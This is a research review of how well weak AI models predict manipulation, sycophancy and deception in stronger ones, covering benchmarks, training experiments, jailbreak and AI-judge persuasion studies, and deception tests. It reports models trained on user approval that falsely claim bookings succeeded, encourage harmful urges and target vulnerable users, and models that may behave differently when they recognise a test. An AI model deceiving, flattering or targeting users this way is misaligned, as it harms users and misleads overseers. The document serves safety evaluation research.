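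Permission or incentives mattered most for promises and actions, while the situation mattered most for factual claims, meaning how bad the product was, how far the jurors already leaned the other way, or how weak the favoured candidate was. This makes sense for sales, because a seller with a good product gains little from a misleading answer, whatever its instructions. The savings adviser might likewise look honest in tests where the account suits the customer, and the developer would learn little about what it does when the account doesn't.

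Zaman and colleagues noticed this split in the first five tasks and then added Inbox to test it. They predicted in advance that permission would matter at least twice as much as difficulty, and it mattered about six times as much. This is better evidence than a pattern found after the fact, but it is only one successful prediction. Across all 36 combinations of model and task, including those with Inbox, the difference between the two types was not statistically significant after accounting for correlations between results from the same task (p = 0.106). The categories are also debatable, since a bargainer who overstates how much it values the tokens seems to be making a false factual claim.

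Their conclusion about incentives is less convincing. They argue that telling a model it will be judged on a result has no effect unless the reward is part of the task's structure. But in Inbox, Gemini and Grok responded about as much to a stated performance target as to permission. The incentive in Committee, which had an effect, was also just a sentence in the prompt.

Bargaining is the only task with a numerical penalty for lying, and at the highest penalty, lying always lost more than it gained. The five models that reason before answering almost stopped lying at that level, while Llama, the only one that doesn't, barely changed. Only 1% of Llama's lies overstated its value by more than 200 points, compared with 76% to 100% for GPT-5.5, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Zaman and colleagues think Llama wasn't weighing the penalty at all. If so, Llama is an example of Carroll and colleagues'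 point that a model can face an incentive without acting on it. Tests on a weaker model like Llama would understate both how much a stronger model lies when it gains from lying and how readily it stops when it doesn't. But Llama is only one model, and Claude's lies were nearly as small.

### From one task and model to another

Zaman and colleagues didn't compare weaker and stronger versions of the same model, so what their result means for forecasting has to be inferred. Someone who uses a weaker model's behaviour on one task to predict a stronger model's behaviour on another has to allow for both the change of model and the change of task. If the two changes are independent and the relationships are roughly linear, the correlation across both is the product of the correlations across each.

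In the persuasion experiments by Chen and colleagues, companies' rankings had a correlation of at most 0.8 with the rankings of their next models. If we optimistically assume the same figure for manipulation, and multiply it by a correlation of 0.055 between tasks, the forecast would have a correlation of only 0.04 with the outcome, which is useless. Even if the correlation between tasks were 0.55, which no pair of tasks exceeded, the forecast's correlation with the outcome would be only 0.44.

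The savings developer should therefore test the small model on the job the large one will do, with the same sales instructions and some accounts that are bad for the customer. A bargaining game or a general manipulation score would be a poor substitute. Using the right task removes only one of the two sources of error, the one the developer controls.

### Simulated listeners and AI judges

All these figures also depend on how good the simulated listeners and the graders are. Yue and colleagues checked their judge against 14 human annotators on 1,680 conversations and found a correlation of 0.459. The judge's scores therefore account for only about 21% of the variation in the human scores, though Yue and colleagues consider the correlation strong support for the judge. The human annotators were also inconsistent, and some gave totals as high as 120.

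Averaging over 1,000 conversations removes much of the random error but none of the judge's systematic bias. The judge was told to count even "one extra empathetic sentence" as possible manipulation and not to give zeros lightly. Shah and colleagues cite earlier research showing that AI judges tend to favour longer answers and their own output. The judge, GPT-4o, scored three other OpenAI models, all of which ended up in the less manipulative group. That result may well be correct, but repeating it with another company's judge would make it much more credible.

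Simulated listeners can make a model look more or less persuasive than it is. CogManip instructed its simulated user, GPT-4o, to waver with a probability of 30% to 60% whenever the model targeted one of the user's weaknesses, so the prompt partly determined how effective manipulation would be. Yue and colleagues report a correlation of −0.89 between how much a model manipulated and how well the user resisted, but the same judge scored both. In the game designed by Moore and colleagues, on the other hand, o3 did far worse at persuading a simple program than at persuading people.

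One debate run by Zaman and colleagues shows how much a model's measured success at manipulation can depend on the other participants. The debate was about the true claim that Missouri repealed its school segregation laws about 22 years after the Supreme Court ruled such laws unconstitutional. GPT-5.5 argued that the laws had had no force since the ruling, so the later repeal was only a formality. The Claude model defending the claim then conceded the debate, and one juror's belief in the claim fell from 85% to 5%. This was counted as a very successful manipulation by GPT-5.5, but an opponent less willing to concede might have kept the juror's belief much higher.

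These scores also don't show whether a model behaved differently because it recognised a test. Zaman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure this. If stronger models are better at recognising tests, their scores could fall without any change in how they treat real users.

Rule-based scoring avoids the judge's bias, but it works only for some kinds of manipulation. In the sales task, the scoring program's results matched a human check on all 30 sampled answers. A similar program that classified remarks in the committee's discussion matched human classifications only 77% of the time, and the researchers dropped it. Flattery and false neutrality, two of the most common strategies in CogManip, are even harder to score with rules. For now, the trends that matter most to a developer like the savings company depend on the least reliable kind of scoring.

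## Training experiments: manipulation produced in small models

Benchmarks measure manipulation that models already show. Researchers can also take a well-behaved small model, reward it for something it can get through manipulation, such as users' approval, and see which strategies develop. They call the result a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people. They hope that a stronger model would learn the same strategies from the same reward.

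### Rewarding a model for approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on approval from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all conversations. In each round of training, another language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the model towards the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations, treated as a thumbs up, and away from the lowest-rated sixteenth, treated as a thumbs down.

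| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as gambling | Encouragement | To praise the urge and sometimes help the user act on it |
| Booking: the user wants a ticket, but the booking tool always fails out of sight | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had worked, talk the user out of it or keep asking for details |
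| Advice: the user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Users who tried it enjoyed it and rated later replies higher | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics: the user's question reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from the pharmacy. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to hide it.

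Nobody had instructed the model to lie or flatter, and before training it had rarely done either in most of the settings. This is good evidence that the reward caused the behaviour. The model also matched its strategy to the users, lying where they couldn't check and leaving out drawbacks where they were undecided.

Blocking one manipulation strategy could lead a model to learn another. When the researchers used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped claiming success but learned to discourage people, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy setting, the filter eventually caught almost every conversation, but the model still learned to encourage harmful urges. Williams and colleagues think it extrapolated from the replies that passed the filter, since the slightly more indulgent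 ones got higher ratings. A developer who filtered the savings adviser's training data for false claims about fees might therefore get an adviser that discourages customers from asking about fees.

### Targeting vulnerable users

In these experiments every user rewarded harmful replies, which is implausible for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Vulnerable users, whose background notes implied that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging their harmful urges. The rest, whose notes described them as independent, rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

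The model learned to target vulnerable users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one follow-up, the notes distinguished vulnerable users only by their preference for red over blue, and the model learned to target them even faster. In another, the two groups had identical backgrounds, so the model had to work out who was vulnerable during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users.

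But half the users in these follow-ups were vulnerable, which makes targeting much easier. Suppose that flattery raises a vulnerable user's rating by 2 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. If p is the probability that a particular user is vulnerable, flattery raises the expected rating when

2p > 3(1 − p)

or when p is above 60%. If half of all users are vulnerable, a clue that is 1.5 times as common among them as among other users is enough to reach that level. If only 2% are vulnerable, the clue has to be about 74 times as common. Notes that all but call someone gullible could be that informative, but most real conversations probably are not. (A bank's records of a customer's past purchases and complaints might come closer.)

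In an online post, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of vulnerable users matters more than their share. Two per cent of a million users is 20,000 people, which is plenty of training data. That much data should help a model find a subtle clue to who is vulnerable, but it doesn't make a weak clue more informative. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that targeting can survive when vulnerable users are rare, but weaker evidence that it would arise without clear clues.

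### What the standard tests missed

Williams and colleagues then ran the trained models on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. Even when all users had rewarded harmful replies, the scores got only slightly worse for the therapy and politics models and stayed about the same for the booking model. The advice model became less sycophantic on the tests as its advice became more harmful. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the therapy model's scores were no different from the original model's.

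The sycophancy tests covered quiz questions and feedback on poems, arguments and mathematics, with no sign that the user was vulnerable, so a model that misbehaves only with vulnerable users will pass them. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the test scores without making the therapy model much less harmful, which made the problem harder to detect. In a reply to a commenter, Williams and colleagues guessed that the tests would detect far more if they included the background notes of a vulnerable user.

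In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models of different sizes toward a more ordinary goal, warmth. The models' error rates on tasks such as medical advice rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they more often endorsed users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. Their performance on standard benchmarks held up, so those benchmarks had a similar blind spot. The savings developer might have good reasons to want a warm adviser and end up with one that agrees with anxious customers' mistakes.

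### Whether other models learn the same strategies

Williams and colleagues also trained three of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Harmful behaviour increased in all three, so the incentive had an effect across a more than tenfold range of sizes. Any trend with size is hard to infer, because the researchers put less effort into tuning the training for Gemma and regard the results as lower bounds.

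Even models of the same size can respond differently to the same incentive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. An audience of 20 simulated people commented on the models' competing messages and chose between them. The table shows how often GPT-4o detected each problem before and after training on the winning messages and the comments.

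| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasise that these problems grew even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms, however. Disinformation on social media nearly tripled in Qwen but fell in Llama, so someone who tested only Llama would have concluded that competing for attention reduces disinformation.

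Some effects of training may not appear in small models. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested for this effect in GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each open model on code with security flaws and another on secure code, then compared how the two completed 240 sentences about subjects such as deception, power and violence. A second language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. The table shows how much worse the copy trained on insecure code scored in two runs with different random seeds.

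| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |

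Including GPT-4o, which also became misaligned, the correlation between size and the effect was 0.67. Models with more than 200 billion parameters account for most of it. Dickson and colleagues had earlier studied models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found a weak trend in the opposite direction, which could have been chance. A forecaster who relied on those smaller models would have expected little or no misalignment in the large ones. (Size is not the whole explanation, since the two DeepSeek models are equally large, and the one with post-training was affected more.)

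By contrast, all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned on reckless medical advice became misaligned, including the small ones, although the effect still grew with model size (a correlation of 0.90). One likely reason is that bad medical advice is much closer than insecure code to the harms in the test. Small models may therefore be a reasonable guide to behaviour that training rewards directly, but a poor guide to how far it will spread. If the savings developer's training rewards hiding the withdrawal penalty, the small adviser will probably learn to hide it. But the developer may need to test a much larger model to find out whether the adviser also becomes deceptive about unrelated matters.

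Stopping training early can sometimes reduce this risk. In the code experiments, models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid the misalignment by stopping early while keeping at least 90% of the progress on the task. This didn't work for the medical advice, where the task and the harm were too similar.

These experiments show that a reward can produce a strategy in models able to carry it out. They don't show how often a stronger model will use that strategy after ordinary training, which combines many rewards with safety measures. They also can't rule out subtler strategies. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to 10 turns, but training became unstable, and harmful behaviour increased no more than in conversations of one or two turns. A stronger model trained with better methods might learn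 to build a customer's trust over weeks, and these results don't show what that would look like.

### Which stage of training causes the change

Researchers can also use small models to find out which part of training makes a model more persuasive or sycophantic, because repeating each stage is practical at that size. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) examines this using a version of Llama 3.1 8B and 835 American participants. Each participant read texts from one of five sources on ten issues, such as whether to abolish the penny.

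| Source of the texts | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Llama trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same model, then trained on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model, then trained to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

The conspiracy training came first because without it the model refused to make texts more persuasive, even though other developers had already removed most of its tendency to refuse. Training on persuasive arguments then increased the effect by 0.076, a small to moderate gain (0.30 standard deviations). The last stage added almost nothing (95% interval about −0.05 to 0.06, calculated from the published averages), and another gain as large as 0.076 would be hard to reconcile with the data.

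This is roughly the reverse of what Hackenburg and colleagues found in conversations, where imitating persuasive examples barely helped and choosing replies with a reward model helped a lot. The two studies differ in many ways. Dalmiere and colleagues used the same set of arguments for both of their last two stages, so the model may have had little left to learn in the final stage. Still, the stage that matters most in one small model may not matter most in another.

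The GPT-4 result is even harder to generalise from. It conflicts with most other experiments, and in a supplementary analysis that accounted for people's starting views, GPT-4 was ahead of the neutral text by 0.10 to 0.15.

In August 2026, Blank, Ying and colleagues traced sycophancy to training data that contained no obvious sycophancy (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*). They studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. To measure sycophancy, they asked factual questions that the model answered correctly, told it in various ways that it was wrong, and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. The rate was 12% after the model had learned from example answers and 32% after the next stage, preference optimisation. In that stage, a model sees a preferred and a rejected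 reply to each prompt and learns to favour the preferred kind.

About half the pairs came from two other models, the teachers. Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred replies and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The larger teacher was 22.5 times as likely to give in to pressure, and the model in training apparently learned this difference along with the difference in quality. When Blank and colleagues trained it on these pairs alone, its sycophancy rate was 35%. When they swapped the labels, making the smaller teacher's replies the preferred ones, the rate was 0.6%.

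Inspecting the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 11 conversations included a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. Preferred replies endorsed the user's position slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). Removing the 60,000 examples that looked most responsible did not reduce sycophancy, although the method used to select them had worked for another unwanted behaviour.

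The teachers' own behaviour was a much better guide. Blank and colleagues trained the model on replies from 15 pairs of teachers and compared the results with

ln(s₁ / s₂)

where s₁ is the sycophancy rate of the teacher that wrote the preferred replies and s₂ is the rate of the other teacher. This quantity explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy. Larger teachers were often more sycophantic, so the common practice of using a strong model for good examples and a weak one for bad examples could pass sycophancy on by accident.

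Blank and colleagues did not test whether this also holds for larger trained models. If it does, a developer could learn more about the next model's sycophancy from the models that will write its training data than from its predecessor. The savings developer could find little flattery in the current adviser, switch teacher models for the next one, and get a much more sycophantic model even if the training data contained no flattering replies.

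### Whether simulated users are too easy to manipulate

Most of these experiments can be criticized for using prompted language models in place of real users. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the booking tool always failed, and simulated users who tried something harmful were happier as a result. In three of the four settings, the simulated user was the same Llama model that the trained chatbot had started from. If real people would give a thumbs down to a therapist who praised their gambling, the results reflect the simulation more than the effects of user feedback.

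Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the setup are unrealistic. They say they aimed to show that manipulation can develop in plausible situations, not to measure how often it would. Their main reply is that harmful behaviour can develop even if only a small minority of users reward it, because a model can learn to target that minority. Real users may reward it because they like validation, rate a reply before its consequences appear, or can't see what the chatbot has done. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing real people that wrong answers were right.

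The point about what users can see is the most persuasive part of this reply, because it applies to careful customers as well as gullible ones. Someone who has just opened a savings account can't penalise the adviser for not mentioning a charge the customer won't discover until next year. The argument about a vulnerable minority is weaker, because it depends on how well a model can identify those users from realistic clues.

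A comparison by El and Zou suggests that simulated audiences can predict some human preferences well. Their simulated customers chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions over the original model's about 56% of the time, and real people did so in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This supports using the simulation to measure which descriptions sell. Misrepresentation rose by only about 0.3 percentage points, far too little to explain the preference, so the result doesn't show that people reward deceit.

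Real feedback appears to reward sycophancy less than the simulated users did. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human judgements about chatbot replies. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user was right. For mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points in one collection and −2.3 in another, so the incentive for sycophancy depends heavily on who gives the ratings and how researchers ask for them.

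They also trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on scores from an AI judge. The judge's instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony, which the researchers had picked because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately only modestly more often, by 2.95 percentage points, than one whose judge was told to play down the same values.

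A small group of users could reward much worse behaviour without noticeably changing these averages, so they don't refute the argument about minorities. They suggest, however, that a savings developer should expect ordinary feedback to produce extra agreement more often than extreme manipulation.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) lists the same two gaps among its limitations. Its audience consisted of language models, and it did not test whether larger models change in the same way. The savings developer could partly fill both gaps by training small adviser models of several sizes on real customers' ratings, then reading the models' replies to customers like those who later paid the withdrawal penalty.

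## Transfer studies: does what influences one model influence another?

Most of the benchmarks and training experiments used language models as the audience, so their results depend on the audience model as well as the model being tested. Suppose the small savings adviser warns a simulated customer that an offer is about to end, and the customer, played by another small model, opens the account. The developer has learned that a weak model uses this tactic and that it works on a weak model. These are separate findings, because a stronger adviser might keep using the tactic while a stronger simulated customer ignored it. Neither shows what a real customer would do.

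Manipulation strategies that work on a model also matter when that model is an AI judge, because developers sometimes train the next model on a judge's scores.

### The capability gap

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how well models could jailbreak each other, which means getting a model to produce something harmful that its developer trained it to refuse. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 harmful requests. They first removed the attackers' safety training, so the results reflect ability rather than willingness. An attacker succeeded on a request if any of up to 25 attempts worked, so single-attempt success rates would be lower.

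The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often. Against a given attacker, targets became much harder to jailbreak once they scored higher than the attacker did. The median curve across targets was

logit(success) = 1.73 × [logit(a) − logit(t)] − 0.79

where a and t are the attacker's and target's scores as proportions, and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The part in square brackets is the capability gap, which is zero when the two models are equally able.

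Against a target that scores 50%, an attacker that also scores 50% succeeds on about 31% of the 50 requests. The success rate is about 4% for an attacker that scores 20%, about 18% for one that scores 40%, and about 48% for one that scores 60%.

When fitted only to targets from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the curve still closely matched the results for newer commercial models. This is decent evidence that the relationship carries over to new models. But the commercial models were all stronger than every attacker, so the check doesn't cover attackers that are as strong as their targets or stronger.

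Four early Llama models (all three sizes of Llama 2 and the smallest Llama 3) were far harder to influence than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect the cause was unusually heavy safety training, which also made Llama 2 refuse some harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the general trend. A developer can therefore make a model harder to influence than its ability would suggest, but the developer's next model may not be as resistant.

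Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in social sciences, such as psychology, than with their scores in technical subjects. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers draw on psychological insight. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because more capable models score higher on nearly everything and a psychology exam doesn't measure persuasion. Still, a developer who tracks only mathematics and coding scores could misjudge how good the next model will be at influencing others.

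The curve may also make weak models look worse at persuasion than they are, because some were marked as failing when they didn't write an attempt in the required format. Similarly, the smallest models in the single-message experiments on people failed to argue the assigned side. Specialised training could also make a weak model a better attacker than its test score suggests. According to Panfilov and colleagues, attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones, while some tactics found by humans work on many models.

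### Persuading AI judges

Stronger models aren't always harder to influence. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 14 AI judges mark incorrect solutions to mathematics problems from 0 to 5, with and without added persuasive wording that had no bearing on the mathematics. All 14 judges gave the persuasive versions higher marks in at least some cases, with average increases of up to 8%. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 raised its marks more often than the 8-billion version, and GPT-4o more often than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

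Hwang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be more susceptible because they understand persuasive language better. But their detailed results for four judges on six sets of problems show the opposite pattern in two other comparisons. The table gives the number of sets on which each kind of appeal raised a judge's average mark.

| Appeal | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
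|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with past marks | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Reciprocity for the writer's effort | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| The judge's own role | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Authority | 6 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Flattery | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Majority opinion | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Pity | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total out of 42 | 40 | 30 | 34 | 14 |

The larger Qwen model raised its marks less often than the smaller one, and GPT-4o raised them much less often than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the appeals only added noise, we would expect about 21 increases out of 42, so GPT-4o seems to have lowered marks for persuasive wording more often than it raised them. The safest conclusion is that greater strength doesn't reliably protect a judge, but the evidence that it makes judges more vulnerable is weak.

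The table also shows that results from a weak listener can be a poor predictor of which tactics will work on a stronger one. Appeals to consistency and reciprocity worked on all three other judges and usually on GPT-4o. Appeals to authority also worked on those three almost every time, but they worked only once on GPT-4o. A tester who used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the listener would have found that nearly everything worked, and couldn't have told which tactics would still work on GPT-4o.

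Step-by-step reasoning didn't necessarily help either. When the smaller Qwen judge reasoned this way before marking, persuasive wording tended to have a larger effect, because the judge often repeated the wording in its justification.

### Disagreements between large and small models

*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary disagreement, whereas the previous two studies used messages designed to influence the listener. It tested seven open models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, on answering yes-or-no questions and classifying short texts, for instance as sarcastic or literal. When two models disagreed, one (the listener) read the answer and explanation of the other (the speaker) and then answered again. The influence score is the increase in the probability that the listener gives the speaker's answer, from 0 (no change)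 to 1 (a complete reversal).

Most scores were above 0.5, so the models often gave up their original answers. Larger models appeared more persuasive on average, mainly because of tests in which a model disagreed with a copy of itself. When the large and small versions of Gemma or Llama disagreed with each other, the small one was at least as influential as the large one. Qwen was the exception, since its small model had little influence on its large one.

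Average influence varied more across listeners (standard deviation 0.19) than across speakers (0.10). Confident listeners could still be swayed. Gemma 27B almost always gave the same answer when asked repeatedly whether a text was sarcastic, yet its average score as a listener on that task was 0.89, the highest of any model.

A listener's susceptibility also depended on the setup. Llama 70B had an influence of only 0.13 on Qwen 72B in the sarcasm task, but this rose to 0.76 when Laustsen and colleagues removed Qwen's own earlier answer from its prompt. A tester who tried only one setup could have concluded that Qwen was very hard or very easy to influence.

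A master's thesis by Roy (2025), *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, found a similar pattern among four Qwen 1.5 models with 1.8 to 14 billion parameters. The models played characters who argued about propaganda claims. The 7-billion-parameter listener changed its beliefs the most, the smallest changed less, and the largest hardly changed. Making the speaker larger did little to increase the change in the listener's beliefs and sometimes reduced it.

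One possible reason is that a listener needs some ability to follow an argument and more ability to resist it. The smallest model may not have followed the arguments well, while the largest may have had more stable beliefs. If so, a tactic that fails on a very small listener might work on a medium-sized one and fail again on a large one. But Roy measured how much beliefs changed, not in which direction, so a listener that moved away from the speaker's position also counted as persuaded. This could matter because Laustsen and colleagues found that 7% to 15% of exchanges backfired, depending on the task.

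*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no clear ranking of frontier models by persuasiveness, and the results varied with the listener and the setting.

### Strategic persuasion with a fixed listener

If listeners differ so much, the effect of a speaker's strength should be easier to see when the listener stays the same. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had seven models argue for claims to Llama 3.1 8B, which gave its position on a scale from 1 to 7. Their setup draws on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how a speaker influences a rational listener by choosing what information to reveal.

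Over three rounds of conversation, DeepSeek-R1 moved the listener by 1.27 points, Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 1.04, GPT-4o by 0.62, Llama 3.3 70B by 0.44 and Llama 3.1 8B by 0.42. The most capable models did best, but size alone explained little, since the larger Llama model has about nine times as many parameters as the smaller one and moved the listener only 0.02 points more.

The larger and smaller models mostly used the same strategies. For both, the three most common were citing evidence, appealing to credibility and describing the impact of a choice. But the larger models' messages became less alike as the conversation went on, which Cheng and You interpret as a sign that the models were adapting their approach. Listing the smaller models' strategies would have shown a developer the larger models' main categories, but little about how well the larger models could vary them.

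Cheng and You also kept DeepSeek-R1 as the speaker and changed the listener. Together, the two experiments help explain why studies disagree about how much the speaker matters.

| | Seven speakers, same listener | Three listeners, same speaker |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 0.01 to 0.23 points | 0.23 to 1.48 points |
| Three rounds | 0.23 to 1.27 points | 1.06 to 1.81 points |

With a single message, the choice of listener mattered far more than the choice of speaker. Over three rounds, the gap between speakers grew to about a point and was wider than the gap between listeners, though this last comparison is less certain because seven speakers will usually cover a wider range than three listeners. Roy and Laustsen et al. both studied single exchanges, which gave a strong speaker little chance to use its extra ability. But most of the methods Panfilov et al. tested let the attacker revise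 its approach after a failure.

The difficulty of the task probably matters too. A small model can explain why it thinks a sentence is sarcastic, and nobody had told the speakers in that study to persuade anyone, so greater ability might add little. Overcoming another model's safety training is much harder. A model's strength therefore probably matters most for the long, adaptive manipulations that developers worry about, and least for the single messages that are easiest to test.

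### What a weak model's failure shows

People don't become harder to persuade each time a developer releases a new model, so for a developer worried about human users, the most relevant results are those where the listener stays the same and the speaker gets stronger. On the curve fitted by Panfilov and colleagues, an attacker that scores 20% would succeed on 2 of 50 requests against a target that scores 50%, while an attacker that scores 60% would succeed on 24. The weaker attacker's result is informative only if the developer also knows how success changes with capability. For persuading people, the closest thing to such a curve comes from short political conversations.

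A weak model can also fail to persuade for reasons that have little to do with its strength. In experiments by Cheng and You, a single message from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had essentially no effect on Llama 3.1 8B (−0.01 points). The same model moved Mistral 7B by 1.21 points. Its effect on Llama 3.1 8B rose to 0.21 over three rounds, and to 0.38 after reinforcement learning that rewarded persuasion. The training also somewhat increased its effect on the two listener models it hadn't trained with, so it had learned more than how to exploit one listener's quirks.

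If the small model acting as a savings adviser fails to sell the wrong account, the developer should check whether the simulated customer was unusually stubborn, the conversation was too short or the elicitation was too weak. Even if none of these explains the failure, it is weak evidence about whether a much stronger model would succeed.

A weak model's success is more informative. If the small adviser can talk customers into the wrong account, a more capable one probably can too, unless its developer has trained it not to. It may not be more effective, though, since the larger Gemma and Llama models had no consistent advantage over the smaller ones.

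### From AI listeners to people

Results on AI listeners can help identify tactics worth studying, but they are a poor substitute for measuring effects on people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models with people using an online forum where users say whether a reply changed their view. Models and people agreed on the strongest signs that a reply would persuade, but models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. New information and assertive language also swayed people more than models, while models responded more to formatting and to how closely a reply matched the topic.

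These differences could bias a safety test in either direction. An adviser that frightens customers might look harmless when tested on simulated customers, while one that cites impressive sources might look more dangerous than it is. Credibility was among the three most common strategies in Cheng and You's experiments, so their gains may partly depend on the listeners being AI models. They cite earlier Anthropic research in which a model's ratings of persuasiveness correlated poorly with human judgements.

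In their one check involving people, Cheng and You had 45 participants read 149 conversations and judge whether the AI listener's changes of opinion were reasonable. The results suggested they were. But people may find a listener's reaction reasonable without reacting the same way themselves, and the check covered only one pairing of speaker and listener.

An AI audience sometimes predicts people's responses well, as El and Zou's simulated customers did, but a developer can't assume this will hold for a new task or a new listener. Even the same listener can respond differently under different instructions. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, every model was harder to persuade when it judged the exchange as an observer than when it played the person in it.

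The savings developer could run thousands of conversations with simulated customers to look for worrying tactics, then test a sample of the tactics on real people. The sample should include some that failed on the simulated customers, because otherwise the developer would miss any that work only on people.

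## Manipulation that earlier models or tests had not shown

Stronger models sometimes manipulate people in ways that nobody had recorded in weaker ones. The weaker models may have had the same tendency without anyone noticing, so these cases may be less clear evidence against using weaker models to predict stronger ones than they seem.

Suppose the savings developer's new adviser starts emailing customers about invented deadlines. The old adviser may have invented deadlines too, in conversations that nobody tested, and the developer could have found this by testing more of them. The bank may have only now let the adviser send emails, which the developer could have prepared for by giving the old adviser a simulated email account. The developer may have changed the training, for instance by rewarding sales, and could have first trained a small model on the new reward. But the new adviser may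 instead have a new ability, such as judging who will believe a deadline, and none of these checks would have revealed an ability that the old adviser lacked.

### Deceiving a burglar

*Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) tested whether ten models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, could make someone believe something false. In one story, a burglar asks which of two rooms contains an expensive object. The model plays someone who knows the answer and wants to prevent the theft, so the deceptive choice is to point to the wrong room. In a similar story, the model chooses which of two boxes to label as containing the object. In the harder versions, the burglar expects a trick, so the model can fool him only by telling the truth. Each story had 120 variants, each presented with the options in both orders. The table shows how often the two strongest models chose the deceptive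 option.

| Model | Room | Box | Room, burglar expects a trick | Box, burglar expects a trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90% | 98% | 6% | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 98% | 100% | 12% | 62% |
| ChatGPT, reasoning step by step | Not tested | Not tested | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | Not tested | Not tested | 70% | 73% |

Older models did much worse on the simple stories. GPT-2 XL chose the deceptive option 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and the GPT-3 model text-davinci-003 chose it 63% of the time. Hagendorff concluded that an understanding of deception had emerged in the newest models and did not exist in earlier ones.

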